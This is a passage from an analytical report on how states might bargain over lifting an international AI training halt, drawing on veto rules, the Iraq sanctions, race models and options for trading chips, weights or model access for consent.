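If the two states could easily compensate each other, they would reach the outcome that is better for them jointly under either default, and the default would determine only who compensates whom. This is the Coase theorem. If they cannot compensate each other, the default determines whether the halt continues. States are probably closer to the second case, because the obvious compensation is technology, which is hard to value, and a promise to deliver it is hard to enforce.

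Where the price falls between 8 and 20 depends on who makes the offer. Tsebelis shows that a party able to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the best outcome the other will accept. A leader in that position would pay barely more than 8, while a laggard could demand almost 20. The MIRI draft gives its Technical Body the formal right to propose a higher threshold, but that body has no chips or models to offer in exchange. The two governments would do the real bargaining, and neither would have the exclusive right to make the last offer.

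Making repeated proposals would help a leader much more under majority voting than under a consensus rule. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which the agenda setter can make one proposal after another, each designed to beat whatever the last vote left in place. Over a wide range of conditions, the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default was. The default still matters under a consensus rule because a party with a veto, unlike an ordinary legislator, can reject every proposal and keep the original default, so no sequence of offers can leave it worse off than that.

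The 8 points would compensate the laggard for only one year, but by consenting to lift the halt it also gives up its chance to block in later years. If it expected three more years like the first, it would want at least 24 points, and the leader might still agree because it would otherwise lose 60. This assumes that the leader stays in the agreement. If it would lose fewer than 8 points by leaving, it would not meet the laggard's demand.

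### The sanctions on Iraq

The closest precedent for the rule comes from the UN Security Council. On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The embargo had no end date, so lifting it required a new decision. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) could veto that decision.

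In 1993 the American legal scholar David Caron called this power the "reverse veto". An ordinary veto lets a permanent member stop the Council from acting, while a reverse veto lets it keep an existing action in place even if every other member wants to end it. Caron saw this as a problem for the Council's legitimacy and suggested that the Council could write a different voting rule for ending the action into the original resolution.

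The embargo was just over three years old when Caron's article appeared in October 1993, and it lasted almost ten more. Under the 1991 ceasefire terms, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were eliminated, but the Council had to agree that this had happened, so any permanent member could veto that decision too. During the 1990s France, Russia and China came to favour easing or lifting the sanctions, while the United States and Britain resisted. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons alone. The Council lifted the general embargo in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

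The sanctions on Iraq show that an open-ended measure can outlast the support of most of the powers that approved it, for as long as one or two of them prefer it to the alternative. States also moved away from the conditions they had originally set. The case is much weaker evidence about states that are behind, because the United States and Britain wanted to contain Saddam Hussein's government, not to gain time to catch up with a rival. Continuing the sanctions also had few drawbacks for them.

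The harm fell mostly on Iraq, which had no vote. In an AI halt, a state that blocks resumption also has to live under the halt, so it bears the cost c in the worked example. That should make blocking less attractive than it was in Iraq's case, unless the gain in relative position is large enough to make up for c. The state that most wants to resume would also be in a much stronger position than Iraq was, because it would have the world's most capable AI and could leave the halt.

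### Plan A's missing procedure

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Plan A is only half a deal. The plan sets out how the American and Chinese governments could monitor and, if necessary, destroy each other's data centres, but it has no procedure for deciding what to allow or forbid when they disagree.

The critique cites an episode that the scenario sets in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills while in use. American regulators want to ban it because safety checks happen before release and would miss anything a system learned later. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, the two bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The scenario's general rule is that a training practice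 is banned when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe.

According to the critique, states sign agreements to replace this kind of contest with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is meant to do. Before giving a rival the means to cripple its economy, a government would want to know how the two would settle their disputes. There is also little reason to expect the stronger bargainer to be right about safety. The critique argues that the lack of a procedure for settling disputes is probably not an oversight, since one that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want third countries to hold the deciding vote.

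The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include and still thought they had chosen well. It offered to adopt a better system of international governance if someone proposed one. Even without one, it argued, open research and the mutual threat to data centres would be a significant improvement on the present, and governments could handle disputes case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less willing to sign.

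The two arguments address different questions, so both could be right. The reply compares a working Plan A with no agreement, while the critic doubts that governments would ever reach a working Plan A. The critic has the better case on that narrower point, because governments deciding whether to sign would have to guess their fallback in a dispute.

The scenario seems to have two opposite defaults when the two governments disagree. In the dispute over continual learning, the new method goes ahead unless China agrees to ban it, so the United States has to persuade China. The capability ceiling, however, stays where it is unless both governments agree to raise it, so the state that wants to wait has the advantage. A laggard would therefore benefit from presenting as many disputes as possible as questions about the ceiling, and a leader from presenting them as proposals for new bans.

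The fallback behind both is the destruction of the data centres, which either government could threaten if talks failed. By Romer and Rosenthal's logic, a terrible fallback favours the side that would suffer less from it. The critic suggests that this might be China, if its economy depends less on AI chips than America's. But the stored chips that would survive are supposed to preserve America's old ten-to-one advantage, so the threat might favour the United States instead. Uncertainty about which side is stronger makes a miscalculation more likely. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated danger than secret AI projects.

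Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that better monitoring does not by itself create terms that two governments would both accept. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a share in an international consortium. In the worked example, even if inspectors proved that both states were obeying the halt, the laggard would still want at least 8 points to agree to end it. If American politics ruled out giving China that much in any form it valued, the two states could not reach a deal, however well they could monitor each other's data centres.

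## Which states would want a longer halt

The worked example had a single laggard, which gained whatever the leader lost. Actual laggards differ in how close they are to the leader and in what they could do with extra time. China might catch up with the leader. Several other countries have data centres or make essential equipment for the chip industry but have no frontier developer, and they might use a halt to establish one. Most countries could do neither and would weigh the safety of waiting against the benefits of having better AI sooner.

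### China

Chinese leaders have so far not asked for a halt, though one would expect them to if they thought it would help them catch up. Two days after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo was milder the next day, giving equal weight to development and security and backing the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). On 8 December a reporter asked another spokesperson, Mao Ning, whether China agreed to a coordinated slowdown. Mao did not say yes or no and again favoured talks at the UN, as Zhang reported in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (2026).

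Chinese officials take some of the dangers of AI seriously. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, describes an essay in which the minister of state security set out six principal risks, including a threat to the political regime. But influential people outside the ministries want faster development. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). Huawei's Eric Xu argues that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the risks that American developers report and should therefore build faster (Stan, *‘Speed up their pace’*, 2026). If Xu is right that they cannot yet perceive these risks, their government probably places less value on the safety that a halt would add.

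One reason for China's refusal is a fear of being stuck in second place. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that American calls to slow down are a way of preserving American dominance (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). Goldstein and Salib, two American-trained scholars of AI law and policy, also expect China to reject any deal that makes its second place permanent (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026). They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Soviet history may add to China's suspicion. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls mentioning Soviet-American nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single anecdote from an opinion piece, but it is consistent with the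 official line.

These are objections to a freeze, which would hold China below the leader. They are weak evidence of how China would see a common ceiling that it was free to reach. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) quotes China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, as saying that the relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another" and that the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together. That sounds closer to a ceiling than to a freeze, but it was a remark in an interview, not a statement of policy. So far the two governments have agreed only on a series of talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

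Replying to a critic of Plan A, the AI Futures Project said it expects a state that is falling behind to want a deal more than the leader does. The critic doubts that China sees itself as falling behind. China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, power plants and much else, and its leaders may not believe that a few months' lead in AI would be decisive. The AI Futures Project conceded that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up or failed to see the danger in a gap of a few months.

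China's refusal is evidence that it does not see a halt as an opportunity, but weaker evidence of how it would vote on prolonging a halt it had joined. The refusal could be a bargaining position, since a government that wanted concessions in return for its consent would not begin by sounding eager. And if China would sign only a halt that let it gain ground, it would have a reason to prolong any halt it signed.

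### States with computing capacity but no frontier developer

European states, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and India would gain more from ending their dependence on the United States than from overtaking it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that mid-sized economies that adopt American or Chinese systems depend on suppliers who could copy their data, cut off their service or keep the best capabilities for themselves, while those that avoid these systems fall behind economically and militarily. The paper proposes that such countries pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together.

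A compute cap could help such a project a great deal, because the main obstacle is the cost of entry. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A cap would stop training runs from growing while newcomers built capacity. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, so even a halt of two or three years could change Europe's position considerably.

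The claim that these states would therefore want a longer halt is an inference. Abecassis and colleagues, who argue for a joint project, are researchers and policy specialists and do not speak for governments. The closest thing to an official position is Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which covers human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks, but not the length of a halt on training.

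The same countries would want a freeze to be short, however, or would try to turn it into a ceiling. Their best models are well below the frontier, and a ban on training better ones would keep them dependent for as long as it lasted.

Supplier countries would also weigh their sales. The Netherlands makes lithography machines, South Korea makes memory chips, and Japan makes materials and machinery for chip factories. All three would lose orders if the halt limited chip output, as the MIRI draft allows, but far fewer if factories kept supplying data centres that run existing models. The Gulf states, which are investing heavily in data centres, have a similar interest. Countries outside the United States and China would also grow stronger the longer Plan A ran, because their share of the world's computing capacity would keep rising. But they would have no veto, so they could prolong it only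 through Washington or Beijing.

### States that mainly use AI built by others

Whether the American lead is seven months or three matters little to most countries. A halt would deny them the use of better systems, but it is unclear how much they would miss those systems. In July 2026 officials, companies and academics met in Chengdu under Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants thought the next challenge was to put AI to use, not to develop more powerful models. A government that believed this would expect to lose little from a training halt, because existing models would stay in service. But the forum's members include both the United States and China, and a Chinese minister opened the meeting, so the participants' view is only weak evidence of what countries that mainly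 use AI think.

A user country has no lead to win or lose, so it would want to resume training once the benefits forgone by waiting another year outweighed the added safety. That would make it a less biased judge than either rival, unless somebody paid for its vote. A country that received its Plan A benefits during the halt would want the halt to continue, while one that was promised a share of later gains would want it to end.

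The likely preferences therefore depend on the kind of halt as well as the kind of state. All the entries below are inferences:

| State | Freeze | Common ceiling | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Longer, if its computing capacity keeps growing | Longer until it reaches the ceiling, perhaps 8 to 12 months | Longer, while the cap holds the leader back more |
| Has chips or suppliers, but no frontier developer | Shorter, because it remains dependent | Longer, possibly for years | Longer, because entry stays affordable |
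| Mainly uses others' AI | Depends on safety and payments | The same, with more suppliers to choose from later | The same, with more suppliers to choose from later |

### Why a laggard may want only the leader to stop

Two formal models from 2026 examine how a state or company that is behind would behave if the one ahead paused. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing to build superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. If the leader pauses, the laggard does best to pause as well only if

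C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

The letters C and s do not mean what they meant in the worked example:

- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence. The unit is the value of winning the race safely, so C = 3 means a disaster three times as bad as victory is good.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses the race safely still receives 1 − W.
- s is the probability that a state which races and wins keeps control of what it has built. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, on the basis of surveys of AI researchers.
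- P is the probability that the leader wins if both states make the same choice. It equals 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires.
- B equals (1 − s)/σ and measures how much speed a state gains by skipping precautions.
- e is the constant 2.718.

The leader's condition is the same except that 1 − P replaces P. Because the leader is more likely to win, P is more than one half, so the laggard's threshold is always higher.

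Suppose, for example, that W = 1 and σ = 0.1, as in one of Roussel and colleagues' main cases, and that Δ = 0.2. If both states pause, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning and the laggard 12 per cent. Racing while the other state pauses would raise the laggard's chance by 26 percentage points, to 38 per cent, but the leader's by only 9, to 97 per cent. Because the laggard gains much more from racing, it takes a greater fear of disaster to make it stop.

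With these numbers, both states race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race, a case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader is frightened enough to pause and confident enough of its position to take the risk, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. A smaller prize makes the laggard more willing to pause. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning (W = 0.7), the laggard would pause at a C of about 2.2 instead of 3.6.

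Nobody has measured the perceived cost, C, for any government. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence is American or British, but the laggard has the higher threshold. Chinese statements from late 2026 show little sign that China has reached it. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

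Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern using a different model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Their model has two companies that can change speed at any time, although they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

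In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, the follower always races. The leader decides how far ahead of safety research to go, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. Once the companies are level, they advance together at the rate of safety research, unless they are already too far ahead of it. The follower's racing does no harm in this model, because the danger depends only on the most capable system in existence. It also makes the leader more willing to wait, since a slower follower would prolong the leader's pause.

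This pattern is an equilibrium only if the risk is high enough; otherwise, at least one company could do better by changing its own behaviour. At moderate levels of risk, a race between the two is also an equilibrium. If safety research is far behind, the leader never pauses. The pattern also requires the leader to believe that the follower will stop when it catches up. In one example, the leader slows to the pace of safety research and lets the follower catch up. If the follower then kept racing, the leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it could have earned by racing from the start.

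In both models, the laggard can do best by advancing while the leader waits. Under Subversion, this risks catastrophe for everyone, whereas in the pacing profile the laggard only reaches a level the leader has already reached. A laggard may therefore want a halt that applies to the leader but not to itself.

In both models, each player decides alone whether to advance, and there is no vote on lifting a halt. The models are therefore better evidence of whether a laggard would obey a halt than of how long it would prolong one. A freeze that binds both sides would stop the leader from advancing, but it would also stop the laggard from catching up. If the laggard could veto ending the freeze, it could offer to agree in exchange for permission to catch up.

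### Laggards that refused to freeze

States that are behind have often opposed freezes. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 countries, decides by consensus. In May 2009 its members, including Pakistan, agreed on a programme of work that included negotiating a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Later that year Pakistan blocked the steps needed to begin, and it has blocked the negotiations ever since.

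Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would leave India with a permanently larger stock of nuclear weapons material, so it wants a treaty to cover existing stocks too. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual restrictions, which let it import uranium for power stations and save its own for weapons. Pakistan also used the delay to expand its own production, bringing three more plutonium-producing reactors into operation between about 2010 and 2015.

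The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, at about the same time as the United States and Britain, while the three negotiated a test ban in Geneva. By then the United States had carried out more than 190 tests and the Soviet Union about 80. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The series was too big to have been improvised, so preparations must have begun while the moratorium was still in force. The Soviet Union had other motives besides catching up. The two sides were in a crisis over Berlin, and France, which had never joined the moratorium, had begun testing in 1960.

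Both cases support the view that a state that is behind judges a freeze by its effect on relative strength, but they are poor evidence of how such a state would vote on ending one. Pakistan remains free to produce fissile material while it vetoes negotiations, whereas a state that vetoed lifting an AI halt would itself stay under the ban. The Soviet Union needed nobody's consent to resume. Pakistan's case may be more relevant to how long a consensus rule can protect a determined objector, since Pakistan has held out for 17 years against much stronger states.

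### When the leader would prolong the halt

A halt that keeps laggards behind also keeps the leader ahead, so it may suit the leader too. The worked example assumed that the leader loses some of its lead during a halt and keeps the rest once training resumes. But if the laggard was already catching up before the halt, resuming training would also shrink the leader's lead.

In the British cybersecurity tests, the lag of Chinese open-weight models shrank by about two and a half months between 2025 and 2026. In Gan's main calibration, a year of freeze shortens catch-up time by 3.4 months. These figures measure different things and are only loosely comparable, but China might gain little more from a year of freeze than it was already gaining from open competition. If the freeze also stopped the growth of computing capacity, China would lose even that gain, and the leader, rather than China, would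 have a reason to prolong the halt.

Likewise, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the further ahead the leader is, the less it needs to fear disaster to keep pausing. With the numbers used above, a leader facing a paused laggard would pause at any positive C. If the two were level, each would pause only if C were at least 1.6. A halt that narrowed the gap would therefore make it easier to keep the laggard in the halt but harder to keep the leader in it.

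The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent. It let five states keep nuclear weapons and forbade the other members to acquire them. Its first term ran for 25 years from 1970, after which a majority of members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the United States, Russia, Britain and France pressed for an indefinite extension, while some states without nuclear weapons preferred fixed periods so they could demand progress on disarmament at each renewal. The members extended it indefinitely. However, many states without nuclear weapons also wanted the treaty to last because it restrained their neighbours, so the leaders' wish to protect their advantage was only one reason for the extension.

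American politicians do not appear to see a halt as a way to protect their country's lead. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Qi reports his remarks alongside the Chinese charge that a slowdown would preserve that edge. Each side thus expects restraint to favour the other. They may have different halts in mind, since a pause by American companies alone would help China, but a strict freeze on both countries might not.

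### Telling delay from caution

A state that is behind in AI might vote for a longer halt because it sincerely fears AI or because it wants time to catch up. To tell which, the leading state would have to look beyond votes, for behaviour that would be a greater sacrifice for a state that is stalling than for one that is afraid.

If a state behind in AI gains from waiting because its computing capacity grows, its vote for a longer halt is more believable when it also offers to stop adding chips. But a state that sincerely wants the halt might refuse such limits because it needs chips to run existing models in its hospitals and factories, or wants some in reserve in case the leader breaks the agreement. A state that is stalling to catch up might accept them if it could not obtain many more chips anyway, or if it expected to gain mainly by studying the leader's methods. Suppose, for illustration,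 that a sincere state would accept the limits 60 per cent of the time and a stalling one 30 per cent. A leader that initially thought the two equally likely would, after seeing the other state accept, put the chance that it was sincere at only two in three.

Spending on safety research is a less reliable sign of sincerity, because the money is small compared with the value of narrowing the lead, and some of the research also makes AI systems more useful. Sharing the results would be more convincing, because successful research would remove the stated reason for the halt. However, a poor country might be sincere and still have few researchers to contribute. Official warnings are even weaker evidence, because a government gives up almost nothing by issuing them. China published a new AI safety framework two days after Amodei's appeal, which is consistent with either concern about safety or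 a wish to catch up.

The leader could also ask what evidence would change the laggard's vote. A state that names a specific test in advance has less freedom to invent objections later, though it could still choose a test that it expected nobody to pass, or dispute the result. The sanctions on Iraq showed that powerful states can depart from conditions they have agreed to. And an honest government might be unable to name a test, because researchers do not yet agree on how to show that a very capable system is safe.

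A single government may also want a longer halt both because it fears AI and because it wants time to catch up. China's security minister may fear AI while its industrial planners want time to build data centres, and both could support a vote to extend the halt. The state leading in AI would have an interest in dismissing sincere caution as a tactic.

Dropping an objection in return for payment seems to be the most telling sign that a state was stalling, but it is not conclusive. A payment does not usually make AI safer, yet a cautious state might accept one as compensation for a risk it considered real but modest. It might also ask for something that reduced the risk, such as the leader's safety methods or the right to inspect its laboratories. A state that was only stalling might turn down an offer because it expected a better one. The leader would also see this sign only after making an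 offer, which would show every other state with a veto that objecting can bring payment.

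## Technology demanded in return for consent

In the worked example, the laggard would accept anything above 8 points in return for agreeing to end the halt, and the leader would offer up to 20. Economists call it hold-up when a party extracts a payment by withholding consent that others need. A laggard in AI would probably ask for technology, which is harder to hand over safely than money.

### Where the price would settle

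The two states would have to divide 12 points of joint gain. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes an agreement worth less to both. The more patient party gets the larger share. If a leader and a laggard were equally patient and could exchange offers quickly, they would settle on a transfer of 14 points from the leader. If the leader discounted the future twice as fast as the laggard, the transfer would rise to 16.

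The leading state might well be less patient than those behind it if its companies had costly data centres sitting idle, but the states behind have deadlines too. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Xi Jinping has a reason to keep relations with the United States stable until a leadership congress in 2027.

The terms of a deal also depend on what each side could do without one. A leader that would lose only 12 points by leaving the agreement would not give up 15 to get the laggard's consent. The laggard will concede less for American advanced chips if it expects to make its own within two years.

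Neither side knows the other's limit, so talks can fail even when a deal would benefit both. Suppose the leader thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the laggard doesn't mind going without better AI. In that case c is zero instead of 6, and the laggard's minimum is 14 instead of 8. An offer just above 14 would always succeed and save the leader about 6 points. An offer just above 8 would save it about 12 points but succeed only two times in three, for an average saving of about 8. The leader therefore does better on average with the low offer, but one time in three the laggard refuses it, although both would have gained from a deal at 15.

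The leader could raise its offer after a refusal, but a laggard that expected this would refuse the low offer even if its true minimum were 8. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem is general. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, and either limit might be higher, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

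Arguments about safety become part of the bargaining. The least the laggard will accept is 6 + s and the most the leader will give is 22 − s, where s is the safety each thinks another year of the halt would add. A laggard can therefore ask for more by exaggerating its fear of AI, as long as it doesn't frighten the leader too. If both believed s was 8, the only acceptable deal would be at 14, and if both believed it was higher, no deal would be acceptable to both.

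### What the leader could hand over

If the leader offers technology that helps the laggard catch up, and each month of lead is worth 3 points to both sides, the range of 8 to 20 points equals 2.7 to 6.7 months. A leader seven months ahead might have to give up most of its lead to be allowed to train again. If a month were worth 5 points to the leader and still 3 to the laggard, the leader would agree to give up at most 5.6 months. The leader would do better to offer something the laggard values that doesn't shrink the lead, such as AI-designed medicines or AI services for hospitals.

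Researchers discuss such transfers as benefit sharing, which GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. In their summary of that work, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits. Most of this literature is about economic development or persuading states to join an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that sharing technology could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that benefits from existing AI could form part of an agreement to halt development. Researchers have given little attention to using the same benefits to win a state's consent to end a halt.

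Offering a state benefits it will receive anyway cannot win its vote. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from a right to a say in how it is governed. A leading state that accepted their argument would owe these benefits to states that are behind, however those states voted. Similarly, under Plan A, Astral Codex Ten describes the AI systems of the early 2030s as available to everyone in the world, so the United States would have given away access before any dispute over the capability ceiling.

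The main forms of capability transfer, meaning the transfer of AI technology or access to it, differ in how much control the leader keeps. The entries below are judgements, with money included for comparison:

| Payment | Can the leader take it back? | Does it speed the laggard's own development? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No, but it can stop later payments | Little, unless the laggard can buy chips with it | Hardly |
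| Access to AI models | Yes, at once | Somewhat | Partly, though the provider can monitor use |
| Chips | Only with built-in controls | Yes | Yes, because the owner chooses what to run |
| A share of a monitored data centre | Yes | Yes, if the rules allow research or training there | Less, because inspectors can see the work |
| Model weights | No | Yes, and they close the gap in existing models at once | Yes, because the holder can remove safeguards |
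| Training methods | No | Yes, for every later model | Yes, and third parties may copy them |

Access to a model is the easiest concession to control, because the provider can refuse to help with cyberattacks and can cut off a customer within seconds. Access still helps developers in a state that is behind, who can use the model to write research code or can train their own model on its answers (distillation).

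In the simple version of Gan's model, enough chips to double the laggard's computing capacity would make its own research about 41 per cent faster, if capacity speeds up research as Gan assumes. The catch-up time would then fall from 12 months to 10, or from about eight to six if the laggard depends less on copying. Two months are worth 6 points in the worked example, so even doubling China's computing capacity would be worth less than the 8 points it wants, unless the chips had other valuable uses. If the United States supplied the chips from its own stock, it would give up about a seventh of its capacity, and its own research would slow by about 7 per cent.

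A state leading in AI could keep some control over chips it had delivered. Under Plan A, as Forethought describes it, American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. The leading state could sell chips on similar terms once the built-in controls were good enough.

Weights are a file that can be copied, so the leader can never be sure that it has got every copy back. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a joint project between the United States and its allies, says that participating states may want the trained weights, partly because running a model in several places can be faster and more efficient. A rival would have a stronger reason to want them, because a copy on its own computers cannot be switched off from abroad.

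Training methods are probably the most valuable technology a laggard could receive over time. If the leader shared methods seven months ahead of the laggard's own, the laggard could do nearly twice as much with every chip it already owned. Forethought worries about both how many projects could start a very fast race if a deal collapsed and how fast that race would be. Each laggard given weights or methods could add another project to the race.

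### American chips and Chinese reluctance

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and events since then show how hard it is to judge what the chips would be worth in exchange for consent to a halt. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). From 15 January 2026 American officials reviewed applications to export such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

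China then held up most of the chips itself. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That was more than twice the 231,000 H100 equivalents that Abecassis and colleagues counted in China in October 2025. Beijing was reluctant to rely more on American technology, but Chinese companies wanted the chips badly. The unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

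Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. According to the Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the stop was permanent.

A state that leads in AI would prefer to offer technology that it can later cut off, but a state that is behind will value such technology less for that reason. China's behaviour suggests that the loss of value may be large. That behaviour may also have been a bargaining position or a way to protect Chinese chipmakers, and a government might judge chips differently if they came with a treaty and a guarantee of supply.

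A new American rule shows why a buyer would worry. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will rent significant computing capacity to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already served such companies had 90 days to obtain a licence. The threshold for significant capacity is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule also removed an export classification for model weights that American regulators had said in 2025 they would not enforce.

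Strict controls give the leader more to offer. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that nearly a third of China's advanced computing capacity at the end of 2027 would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If the new rule closed both routes, an offer to reopen them would be worth much more to China. But controls also push China to develop its own chips, so the offer would lose value the longer the leader waited to make it.

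The United States and China have so far kept chips mostly separate from AI safety. The American trade representative said that chip controls did not come up at the May 2026 summit in Beijing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The November summit in Shenzhen left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If ending a halt required China's consent, it would be much harder to keep the two subjects separate.

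### Who has to go first

If the two sides agree on terms and the leader delivers first, the laggard can take what it is given and still vote no. Money would leave the laggard's payoff from delay at 8 points, so it would have the same reason as before to block the decision and ask for another payment.

A large enough transfer of technology could remove the laggard's reason to prolong the halt. With the other numbers unchanged, the laggard would want to resume training once another year of waiting brought it less than 1.3 months closer to the leader. Doubling its chips would not be enough, because in the simple version of Gan's model it would still get about 3.4 months closer in the next year of a freeze, and another veto would still gain it about 6 points. The leader might have to close most of the gap to change the laggard's vote.

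If the lagging state votes to end the halt before it receives the promised technology, the leader can resume training and then refuse to hand the technology over. By then the lagging state has given up its veto, and the leader's advantage may be growing every month. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question what recourse states would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke a benefit-sharing agreement.

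Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have done their part, can work even between enemies. In January 1981 the United States transferred nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an escrow account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England. Algeria confirmed that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, which then got access to part of the money. Escrow would also suit chips, which a neutral country could keep in a warehouse until the vote.

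Technology is harder to trade for consent when it consists of information. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to buy it. A state offered secret training methods in return for its consent would have the same difficulty judging their value. If it were offered a model's weights, it could hold an encrypted copy in advance and receive the key after the vote on lifting the halt, but it would need a way to confirm that the file contained the promised model. Whoever held the key would also be an obvious target for spies.

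The two states could also put the vote and the transfer into one legal act, so that neither took effect without the other. This would work for goods that the leader can deliver in a day. But the leader could still only promise five years of access to AI models, or a share of the computing capacity built after training resumes.

Instalments limit how much either side can lose at once. The American-Chinese trade truce works roughly this way. In November 2025 the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries, and in exchange China suspended new controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). On 24 November 2026 China extended a related pause on its restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, but only until 10 January. A scholar at Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps the option to re-escalate.

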